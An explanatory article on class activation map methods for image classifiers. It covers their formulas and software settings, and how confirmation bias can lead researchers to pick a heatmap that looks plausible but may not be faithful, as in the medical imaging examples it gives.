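# Confirmation bias in choosing explanation methods and settings for class activation maps

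## Class activation maps and the problem of choosing among them

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap laid over an image and meant to mark the parts that a classifier relied on when it scored a particular class. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map might highlight the animal's head but not the lawn behind it. Researchers use these maps to check what a trained network has learned, to find faults in its training data and to show users that a prediction rests on sensible evidence. CAMs are one kind of saliency map, which is any heatmap that scores the parts of an input by their importance for a model's output.

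Medical imaging researchers often use class activation maps (CAMs). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging models. Methods that score regions or features by importance appeared in 37, and Grad-CAM, the best-known CAM method, appeared in 20, more than any other technique. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, of which 47 used some explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM.

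An image can have more than one class activation map. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers since 2016 on generating, refining, evaluating or analysing these maps, and the methods have settings that the user picks. Two defensible choices can produce different maps for the same prediction. The user usually has no known right answer to check the choice against, and often already has an opinion about what the model should be using.

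### From an image to a class score

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which contain many filters, small grids of numbers learned in training. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These totals are large where the local pattern matches the filter, and they form a new grid called the filter's feature map. Later layers apply their own filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so early filters tend to respond to edges and textures, and late ones to larger patterns such as parts of objects.

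Feature maps keep the rough layout of the image, so a high value in the top left of the grid comes from something near the top left of the image. But the maps get coarser in deeper layers. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that the last feature maps often measure 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels. At 7 by 7, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

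The network then turns these grids into one score per class. A simple design averages each of the last feature maps over all its positions (global average pooling), multiplies each average by a weight learned for that class, and adds the products to get the score. Finally, the softmax function converts the scores of all the classes into probabilities.

The original CAM method came out of this design. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a preprint of December 2015 that reached publication in 2016, noticed that one can do the additions in a different order. Write Aₖ(x,y) for the value of feature map k at position (x,y), and wₖ for the class's weight on that map. Instead of averaging each map first, compute the weighted sum at every position,

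M(x,y) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(x,y),

and then average M over all positions. The class score comes out the same. M therefore splits the score into contributions from each position, and M, enlarged to the size of the image and coloured, is the class activation map. Each class has its own weights and so its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

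### The general formula

Later CAM methods mostly keep the weighted sum and change where the weights come from. The common form is

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ).

Here L is the heatmap, a grid the size of the feature maps. Aₖ is the k-th feature map at the target layer, which the user chooses and which is by convention the last convolutional layer. The weight wₖ represents that feature map's importance to the class, and Σₖ adds the weighted maps position by position. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving only evidence for the class. Software then rescales L and stretches it over the image.

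Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, because their method needs a single weight from each feature map to each class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016; published version 2017) removed that requirement. The method calculates how much the class score would rise if the values in feature map k increased slightly. This is a gradient, which the network's training software computes anyway, and its average over all positions serves as wₖ. On a network of the original design, Grad-CAM gives the original CAM weights up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because maps without it sometimes covered more than the class in question.

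In the original design, the unclipped map adds up exactly to the score. Extending the method to networks with several further layers above the target layer makes wₖ an estimate, because the averaged gradient is only a linear approximation to those layers. Other methods estimate wₖ differently, such as by masking the image or deleting feature maps one at a time. Eshghi and colleagues find no weighting rule that guarantees faithfulness to the model together with fine detail, low computation and use on any network.

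### What a heatmap claims

According to *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024), the message to the user is simply that the network used the highlighted areas for its prediction. Practitioners often say that the model "attends to" or "looks at" a region. As a testable claim, this means that the output depends on the region, so the class score would have changed if the region's content had been different and the rest of the image the same.

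Selvaraju and colleagues ran a check of this kind in 2016. For 2,510 images, they covered one patch at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original CAM, on a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. The numbers support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method, but 0.254 is weak agreement with the reference they had picked as trustworthy. In 2024 Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network whose output could not depend on the lowest part of the image, and CAM methods still highlighted areas there. The 2026 review by Eshghi and colleagues still lists uncertain faithfulness among the recurring gaps of gradient-based methods.

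"Attention" also has a separate technical sense. Transformers, another type of network, contain attention layers that compute how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch. Researchers can plot these weights as a heatmap too, but the weights describe how information moves inside the network. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a patch can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

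### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can match a viewer's expectations without reflecting how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the usual definitions of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction also applies to CAMs. A CAM is faithful if the model used the hot regions, and plausible if a viewer finds those regions sensible.

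They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation was right, they would not need the explanation. Ratings of heatmaps therefore measure plausibility, even when experts give them. They add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input, so it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task. This seems right, and it avoids holding heatmaps to an impossible standard, but it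 does not excuse a map that points to the wrong object altogether.

### Confirmation bias and researcher degrees of freedom

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, quotes Francis Bacon describing it in 1620. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known demonstration in 1960. Participants saw three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets and hearing whether each one obeyed the rule. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers. If the true rule was "numbers increasing in size", every proposal got a yes, so the answers gave participants no sign that their guess was wrong.

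The participants had nothing to gain from their guess, so the bias can occur without a motive. They erred by collecting observations that would have turned out the same whether the guess was right or wrong. Nickerson calls an observation diagnostic only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

Bias can influence the many decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data, each defensible and few of them fixed beforehand. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for these decisions. One example is how to treat implausibly quick responses in reaction-time experiments. Roughly 30 articles used cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, as well as several other kinds of rule. Because none of these is wrong, researchers can easily justify any of them after seeing the results.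 In the paper's simulations of data with no real effect, a researcher who exploited four common degrees of freedom got a "significant" result 61% of the time, against a nominal 5%.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, applied the idea to pictures of what networks do. They warned that inspecting such pictures by eye can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see what they bring to the inkblots, and that it adds researcher degrees of freedom. They wanted explanations to yield hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same demand. It argues that newer methods, which intervene on a network's internal parts, come closer to meeting this demand but still have structural limits.

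Leavitt and Morcos also said that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally". Cherry-picking means showing a favourable explanation while withholding others that were available. Someone may do it to deceive. A researcher with confirmation bias, in Nickerson's sense, does it without noticing, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Nickerson concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A reader of the finished paper cannot tell them apart at all, because the paper shows the same single heatmap either way. Simmons and colleagues attribute the searching they describe to ambiguity and the wish for a result, neither of which requires malice.

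### The tumour and the mark

Domeniconi and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong with heatmaps. A network learns to tell X-rays that contain a tumour from X-rays that do not, but every tumour image happens to have a small cross at the bottom, and the network learns to rely on the cross. A heatmap that correctly highlights the cross will seem bad to a user who expected to see the tumour highlighted.

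Suppose the mark sits in a corner of the scan, and a researcher does not know which of the two cues the network uses. At the target layer, one feature map has the value 4 over the tumour, another has the value 4 over the mark, and both are zero elsewhere. The first CAM method gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.9, so the heatmap's value is 0.8 at the tumour and 3.6 at the mark. A second method gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the heatmap's value is 2.8 at the tumour and 1.2 at the mark. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the general formula. The network, image and prediction are the same in both cases, so the two maps cannot both be right about which cue matters more.

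The researcher believes that the network has learned to recognise tumours. When the first heatmap highlights the mark instead, the researcher has legitimate reasons to distrust it, since gradients can be noisy and the target layer may have been a poor choice. The researcher then tries another method, and perhaps another layer, until a map highlights the tumour, and puts that map in the paper. If the first map had highlighted the tumour, the researcher would not have tried a second. If the network in fact relies on the mark, the published figure supports a false belief but looks just like one that a sound network would have produced.

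Such marks are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the features that correlate with disease labels in training data but have no medical meaning. Researchers call these features shortcuts. It is also not unusual to treat a match between the heatmap and the lesion as evidence in the model's favour. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM the de facto standard for medical images and uses it to verify that a model focuses on meaningful anatomy. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* describes comparing the highlighted regions with lesions as "strengthening confidence" in the model. However, *Explainability agreement between dermatologists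 and five visual explanations techniques*, a study of melanoma classifiers, raises confirmation bias as a difficulty in having people evaluate heatmaps.

The error can last because routine work does not expose it. A biopsy can eventually expose a wrong diagnosis, but there is no comparable check for a heatmap, because the correct map depends on what the trained network does internally, which nobody knows. Domeniconi and colleagues call ground truth for real images "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason, and instead use artificial images in which only one cue can predict the label. A heatmap that matches a radiologist's outline of a tumour has only been shown to be plausible, because the outline records where the tumour is, not what the network used. Accuracy on held-back scans does not reveal the error either if those scans also carry the mark.

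Evidence from outside the heatmap can help. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The network was also misclassifying several female doctors and male nurses, and a count of the training images showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The first network had reached 82% accuracy at test time. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

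## The choices that produce a heatmap

fchollet (2020), in *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a tutorial for the Keras deep-learning library, runs a network on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network's two highest class scores are 4.61 for "chow", a breed of dog, and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat". About a dozen choices separate those scores from a finished heatmap. A few decide what the map is supposed to explain, several decide how to estimate it, and the rest only affect how the estimate looks on the page. Software makes most of these choices by default, and the defaults differ between packages.

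### What the map explains

The user needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training. A different checkpoint produces different feature maps and gradients, so the highlighted area can move even if the predicted label stays the same. Researchers who train their own network normally explain the checkpoint whose accuracy they report, and those who download one tend to use the standard version. For example, the sample code on the pytorch-grad-cam library's PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, loads the default published weights for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

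The map also depends on a target class. According to pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, an older guide to the same library, the software uses the highest-scoring class if the user doesn't name one. The Keras code does the same. For the photograph, this produces a map for "chow", and the user has to request the cat's map separately. When a network misclassifies an image, the default map explains the wrong label. A map for the correct label may look more sensible, but it explains the score of a class that the network didn't rank first. Finer-CAM, a newer method that Eshghi and colleagues review, explains why one class scored higher than a similar one.

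The map can explain either the raw class score or the probability that the softmax function makes from it. Write s꜀ for the raw score of class c and p꜀ for its probability. The gradient of the probability with respect to the feature maps A is

∂p꜀/∂A = p꜀ (∂s꜀/∂A − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂sⱼ/∂A).

The sum is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A feature map that raises every class score equally therefore gets no weight. Suppose "chow" and "Egyptian cat" were the only two classes. Their probabilities would be 56% and 44%, and a fur texture that raised both scores equally would contribute to both raw-score maps but to neither probability map.

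*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes Grad-CAM as using the raw class score. The Keras tutorial removes the softmax to obtain this score. In MATLAB, MathWorks' *gradCAM* uses the network's final layer by default, and its first example names the softmax layer. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) also uses softmax probabilities for its brain scans. A figure can usually be called "Grad-CAM" without a caption stating which was used, although raw-score and probability maps explain different outputs and can both be faithful.

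### The target layer

The usual target layer is the last convolutional one because, according to Domeniconi and colleagues, maps from shallow layers tend to be noisy and less specific to a class. However, the last layer has a lower resolution. A shallow layer may have a grid of 56 by 56 cells, 64 times as many as the last layer's 7 by 7 grid for the same image.

MathWorks's software picks the layer itself, using the last one that still has a spatial grid, though MathWorks warns that this choice might not be the most suitable. The pytorch-grad-cam library leaves the choice to the user and suggests a layer for each common network. It also accepts a list of layers and averages their maps. Its PyPI page recommends this to users who are "not sure what layer will perform best", but doesn't define "best" at that point.

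### Nine weighting rules

The weighting rule combines the target layer's feature maps into one grid. In the table, Gₖ(x,y) is the gradient of the class score s with respect to Aₖ(x,y), the value of feature map k at position (x,y). Z is the number of positions, and Sₖ is the sum of the values in feature map k. When a rule gives each feature map a single weight wₖ, the heatmap is L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), as before. The formulas largely follow the common notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, apart from constant factors that later rescaling removes.

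| Method | Formula | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | wₖ = the final layer's weight from map k to the class | Reads the weight directly from the network |
| Grad-CAM | wₖ = (1/Z) Σ Gₖ(x,y) | Averages the gradient over all positions |
| Grad-CAM++ | wₖ = (1/Z) Σ aₖ(x,y) ReLU(Gₖ(x,y)), with aₖ = Dₖ / (2Dₖ + SₖEₖ) | Averages only positive gradients, adjusted by the score's second and third derivatives, Dₖ and Eₖ |
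| XGrad-CAM | wₖ = Σ Aₖ(x,y) Gₖ(x,y) / Sₖ | Averages the gradient, counting positions more where the feature map is strong |
| HiResCAM | L = ReLU(Σₖ Gₖ(x,y) Aₖ(x,y)) | Multiplies gradient and feature map position by position |
| LayerCAM | L = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(Gₖ(x,y)) Aₖ(x,y)) | Does the same with positive gradients only |
| Score-CAM | wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) | Masks the image with each feature map and records the class score sₖ |
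| Ablation-CAM | wₖ = (s − s₋ₖ) / s | Sets feature map k to zero and records the lower score s₋ₖ |
| Eigen-CAM | L = ReLU(Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(x,y)) | Takes v, the feature maps' first principal component |

Grad-CAM is usually the default. Grad-CAM++ was designed to do better on images with several objects of the same class. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a feature map, which is safe as long as the values cannot be negative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used a network whose feature maps can contain negative values, and XGrad-CAM did worse than chance at locating tumours. They rightly do not judge the method by this result, but a user who switches methods in a menu would get no warning of the problem.

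LayerCAM and HiResCAM differ in how they handle evidence against the class. If one feature map adds 3 to the score at some position and another subtracts 3, HiResCAM gives that position 0, while LayerCAM drops the negative gradient and gives the position 3. Eshghi and colleagues describe using LayerCAM to collect fine detail from shallower layers, so the choice of rule is tied to the choice of layer.

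Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. They run the network again for each feature map, so a layer with 512 feature maps needs 512 extra runs. Score-CAM stretches each feature map to the image's size, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. It computes the weights using exponentials, so every weight is positive and no feature map can count against the class.

Eigen-CAM does not use the class. It finds the combination of feature maps that varies most across the image, so its maps for "chow" and "Egyptian cat" would be identical and cannot explain why one scored higher. PyPI's page describes it as having "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results", where "great" presumably refers to how the maps look. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and with the wrong sign the ReLU keeps the background and removes the object. AiTLAS, a toolbox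 with an adapted copy of the library's code, first subtracts the average from each feature map because, according to a comment in the code, the image otherwise comes out negative.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has one feature map at its target layer, and above it a single linear layer with no constant term. The feature map A and the gradient G are

A = [[4, 0], [0, 2]] and G = [[0, 0], [0, 2]],

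with the top row written first. The class score is the sum of the products at the four positions, 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, so all of it comes from the bottom right. The feature map is strongest in the top left, but the model ignores that position.

Grad-CAM averages G to 2/4 = 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. This map peaks in the top left. If it is read as a prediction of how much the score would drop when each value is erased, it gives 2 for the top left and 1 for the bottom right. The true drops are 0 and 4. HiResCAM multiplies the feature map by G cell by cell, which gives [[0, 0], [0, 4]] and marks only the bottom right.

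The other rules with a single weight per feature map do no better here. XGrad-CAM gives a weight of 2/3, and Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both give 1. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, all three produce the same heatmap as Grad-CAM, [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]]. A researcher who tried all four would see identical heatmaps that are wrong for the same reason.

Averaging can also erase a map. If the top-left gradient were −2 instead of 0, the average would be zero and Grad-CAM would show nothing. HiResCAM would give −8 in the top left and 4 in the bottom right, and the ReLU would then remove the −8.

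These numbers are invented, and real layers have hundreds of feature maps whose errors may partly cancel, but the mechanism is general. Draelos and Carin point out that multiplying a feature map by one number can only keep the signs of all its values or reverse them all. The gradient may indicate a sign change at only some positions, and averaging it loses that information.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

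Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for a particular kind of network. Suppose that a single fully connected layer, which has a separate weight Wₖ(x,y) for every position of every feature map, follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

s = b + Σₖ Σₓ,ᵧ Wₖ(x,y) Aₖ(x,y),

where b is a constant. The gradient of s with respect to Aₖ(x,y) is simply Wₖ(x,y). Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's value at a position is therefore the sum of Wₖ(x,y)Aₖ(x,y) over all feature maps, which is exactly what that position adds to the score. Adding up the whole map gives s − b. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, so its map has no such relation to the score.

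They also measured how far each method's heatmaps were from the "locations the model used" on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The distance was zero every time for HiResCAM and never zero for Grad-CAM. This result adds no evidence for HiResCAM beyond the proof, because the reference locations came from the same calculation as HiResCAM.

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. It does not cover VGG-16, an older network that ends in three fully connected layers. In 2020 Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a class-specific guarantee for every convolutional network and layer, and in 2026 Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues still described HiResCAM's guarantee as holding for certain architectures. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network that fits the proof. That seems sensible,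 but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

The guarantee also concerns cells of the feature map, which do not correspond exactly to pixels. Each cell in a deep layer draws on an area of the image wider than the block it covers when software stretches the grid. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this with the network whose output could not depend on the bottom of the image. They had cut off the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last grid, but cells higher up still drew on pixels below their own blocks, so only the bottom 24% of the image had no influence. HiResCAM correctly gave the 9 rows zero, and stretching the grid then blanked 61% of the image. Unlike the other seven methods tested, HiResCAM marked nothing that the network could not use, but it also left out a large area that the network could use.

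### When the choice makes no difference

Many networks end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer, the design that the original CAM needs. The score is then s = Σₖ wₖ × (the average of Aₖ over its Z positions), plus any constant. The gradient of the score with respect to feature map k is wₖ/Z at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both multiply feature map k by wₖ/Z, while CAM multiplies it by wₖ. Rescaling the heatmap removes the factor 1/Z, so all three methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer.

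If the network instead averages the same feature map, [[4, 0], [0, 2]], and multiplies the average by a weight of 2, the gradient is 0.5 at every position and all three methods give [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. This map was wrong in the earlier example, but it is right for this network because the top left now contributes 2 of the 3 points in the score.

According to Draelos and Carin, ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all have this design. The pytorch-grad-cam library's example uses the last block of ResNet-50, so replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM there would not change the heatmap. The two methods are algebraically equivalent on such a network, so a paper should not present their agreement as independent confirmation.

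This equality can fail at an earlier layer, where the gradient again varies with position. If the probability is used instead of the raw score, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still match each other but no longer match CAM. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not match the other three in general. Ablation-CAM, for instance, multiplies each class weight by the feature map's average strength, so a strong map counts twice.

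### From the grid to the picture

The ReLU normally comes straight after the weighted sum. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, omits it by default and keeps negative values, which can change the heatmap considerably. If three positions have values −2, 0 and 2, rescaling after the ReLU gives 0, 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, rescaling the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so a position with no effect gets a colour from the middle of the scale. However, applying the ReLU can produce a map that is zero everywhere. In the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*, one reply about such a map suggested that the gradients might be mostly negative because the output was saturated.

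The pytorch-grad-cam library offers two kinds of smoothing, both off by default. Augmentation smoothing averages the maps from six versions of the image, with and without a horizontal flip at three brightness levels, after undoing the flips. Eigen smoothing replaces the sum of the weighted feature maps with their first principal component. Users can apply neither, either or both. The library's guide lists them under the heading "Smoothing to get nice looking CAMs" and gives the aim as reducing noise and making the maps "fit better on the objects". A better fit makes a map more plausible, but neither procedure checks whether the network used the object.

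Upsampling stretches the grid to the size of the image. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each value into a block, so the coarse cells stay visible. Bilinear and bicubic upsampling blend neighbouring values into smooth blobs, whose outlines may look more precise than a 7-by-7 grid allows. The Grad-CAM paper used bilinear, while Captum's combined Grad-CAM method defaults to nearest-neighbour because it works for data of any dimension. MathWorks offers bicubic, nearest-neighbour or no upsampling. The fchollet tutorial colours the small grid before enlarging it, which blends colours instead of values and can produce shades that are not on the colour scale.

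Normalisation rescales the map to between 0 and 1, usually for each image separately. The strongest position then gets the hottest colour however little it contributed, and a reader cannot tell a map with a peak of 0.01 from one with a peak of 10. The AiTLAS code subtracts the minimum, then divides by the new maximum, while the Keras code only divides by the maximum. Most maps contain zeros after the ReLU, so the results are the same. But a nearly flat map with values from 0.9 to 1 stays almost uniformly hot with the Keras code, while the AiTLAS code stretches it across the full range from cold to hot.

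A threshold turns the map into a region by keeping only values above a cut-off. Ordinary overlays don't apply one by default, but researchers need one to draw a box or compare the map with an outline. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used half the maximum and repeated the comparison at 0.3 and 0.7. Draelos and Carin tried 49 cut-offs from 0.02 to 0.98 and kept the best one for each method, class and network, so that a poor cut-off would not handicap either method. They used the result to compare segmentations, not faithfulness.

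The last choices are the colour scale and opacity. The most common scale is "jet", which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. The Keras tutorial, AiTLAS and the MathWorks examples all use it. Jet's abrupt changes of hue can make a gradual change look like a sharp border. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*, a Grad-CAM tool for video, defaults to "viridis", which runs from dark purple to yellow. AiTLAS mixes heatmap and image half and half, while the Keras tutorial adds the heatmap at a strength of 0.4 to the full image. A more opaque heatmap hides more of the photograph, including details that might have suggested another reading. These display settings affect how large and how definite the highlighted area looks, without changing the underlying estimate.

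### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Many models also have a "class token" that belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final prediction. CAM software has to arrange the patch tokens back into a grid. The AiTLAS code drops the class token and arranges the rest in 14 rows of 14. The values at each position in the lists then form one feature map, and the same weighting rules apply.

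Choosing the target layer takes more care in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. In the standard design, the classifier uses only the class token after the last block, so the patch tokens at that point don't affect the score and their gradients are zero. PyPI's page suggests a layer at the start of the last block, where the patch tokens can still pass information to the class token. Attention and other steps lie between that layer and the score, so HiResCAM's proof does not apply.

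A token's position is also weaker evidence of where its information came from. Convolution builds locality into the network, as Eshghi and colleagues note, whereas attention connects distant parts of the image. After several blocks, a token in the top left may carry information from the bottom right. With methods designed for transformers, the user therefore also chooses whether to follow the attention weights, trace relevance back through the layers, or use the attention between the class token and the patches. For CLIP, which compares images with text, the user also writes the target prompt, and the map depends on its wording.

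### Counting the maps

The table has eight methods if we exclude the original CAM, which works only on networks of one design. Suppose the user considers one target layer from each of a ResNet's four stages and all four smoothing options. That makes 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 maps for one image, one class and one checkpoint, or 384 if the user also tries three thresholds.

Some of the 128 are duplicates. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map at the last layer of a ResNet under each smoothing option, which removes eight. Many others probably look alike. But the count also omits many options. The library can average any list of layers, so four layers allow 15 combinations, and the total rises to 480. The older guide lists 12 methods and the current PyPI page lists 19. One of the additions, SESS, makes maps for many windows of the image at several sizes and merges them. It has its own settings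 for the number of sizes, the spacing of the windows and the share of windows to skip.

The number of possible maps matters even if no one generates them all. The researcher with the X-ray, for example, stopped at the first map that highlighted the tumour.

### Choosing and combining layers

Three methods from 2026 treat the target layer as a problem to solve instead of a convention to follow, and all three combine several layers. RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues introduced in May, makes a map at each layer in a list, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them:

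L = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where L₁ comes from the shallowest layer and Lₙ from the deepest. Suppose that a shallow map gives 0.8 to both the dog's outline and the edge of the lawn, and a deep map gives 0.9 to the dog and 0.1 to the lawn. The products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the dog keeps its sharp outline and the lawn fades. The reverse also holds: if any one layer's map misses a region, the product misses it too, and the paper acknowledges that RefineCAM cannot recover it.

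RefineCAM users still have to choose a base method, and they must also choose a list of layers, a shallowest layer and a rule for combining the maps. Domeniconi and colleagues compared multiplication with two other rules on 100 images, and multiplication scored highest for four of five base methods. They scored the maps with ARCC, a metric introduced in the same paper that gives compact maps higher scores. One of the other rules, the geometric mean, is a root of the product, so it ranks the pixels in the same order and changes only the contrast. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that multiplication finds more of the evidence than the geometric mean does.

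According to Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Winsor-CAM (Wall and colleagues, 2026) combines Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer and caps outlying values at a percentile that the user picks. The user therefore chooses a percentile instead of a layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues object that including every layer adds redundant or off-target maps, since neighbouring layers often have grids of the same size.

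Their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, changes both the weighting rule and the layers. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map, then splits the table into patterns ranked by how much of the gradient each accounts for. The user chooses k, and the method multiplies the k strongest patterns with the feature maps position by position. Keeping every pattern gives HiResCAM, and forcing the gradient to be uniform across the image gives Grad-CAM. They proved that the single strongest pattern approximates the full gradient better than Grad-CAM's weights do, unless that pattern is itself uniform, in which case the two are equally good.

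They propose choosing layers by the size of the target. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ × H × W cells of a grid with H rows and W columns. They argue from geometry that it should occupy at least four cells, because a smaller target can fall between the centres of neighbouring cells, where the map's peak cannot land. Pituitary tumours in their brain scans covered 1.41% of the image on average, which is 0.9 cells of the deepest layer's 8-by-8 grid and 12.7 cells of an earlier layer's 30-by-30 grid.

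The results fit this prediction. Across all the tumour scans, the peak of the single-layer map fell inside the tumour 25.8% of the time, and adding the finer layer raised this to 43.3%. For pituitary tumours alone, it rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. But under a rule with one weight per feature map, combining the same layers lowered the overall figure slightly, from 20.5% to 18.7%. Whether a second layer helps depends on the weighting rule, so a researcher cannot choose the layers and the rule separately.

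SVD-Fusion CAM adds three settings: the number of patterns k, the set of layers, and the weight of each layer in the final map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose these on separate images and then kept them fixed, so they could not tune them on the images used for the reported results. They selected k = 3 and equal layer weights for the brain scans, and k = 1 with twice as much weight on the deeper layer for ordinary photographs. However, they chose the settings by how well the maps matched human outlines and boxes, which they accept are only a stand-in for what the network used.

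The size rule involves the same assumption. A radiologist can say how much of a scan a tumour covers, and a researcher can use that size to choose which layers to include. If the network relies on a small mark in the corner, the rule should be applied to the mark's size instead, but a researcher who does not suspect the mark will not enter its size. A mark covering 0.2% of the image would occupy about 0.1 cells of the 8-by-8 grid and 1.8 cells of the 30-by-30 grid. Both are below the four-cell minimum, so layers chosen to suit the tumour could be too coarse to place a peak reliably on the mark.

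## How much the choice changes the map

A researcher choosing among 128 maps would have little room for bias if the maps all looked alike. Several groups have measured how much they differ when only one choice changes.

### One network, five methods

In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) compared five CAM methods on colonoscopy images. They trained networks to recognise polyps (growths on the bowel wall) and set aside 1,000 images that came with an outline of the polyp. Their main network, an EfficientNet-B0, gave 172 of these images a score of at least 0.90. For each of the 172, they made a map with every method and checked whether the map's highest point fell inside the outline.

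| Map | Peak outside the polyp |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% |
| Fixed blob in the centre of the image | 47.1% |
| Random heatmap | 82.6% |

A researcher who happened to use HiResCAM would conclude that the network nearly always relied on the polyp, while one who used Grad-CAM++ would conclude that it usually relied on something else. Three of the five methods did no better than a blob that did not depend on the image or the network.

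The 45-point gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is odd, however, because EfficientNet-B0 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the two methods should give identical maps at the last layer before the pooling. The paper's maps come from "the final convolutional block", which may mean a slightly earlier point. Its HiResCAM code came from the pytorch-grad-cam library, so the software may also have differed between the methods. The gap probably reflects a technical detail as well as the choice of method.

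These percentages also measure plausibility, not faithfulness. In 702 of the 721 polyp images used for training, the polyp had been lifted and dyed for removal. On test images, the network recognised 98% of the dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms showed dyed tissue at the edge of a removal site. The network may have learned to use the dye as a shortcut. A peak outside an ordinary polyp could therefore correctly show what the network relied on.

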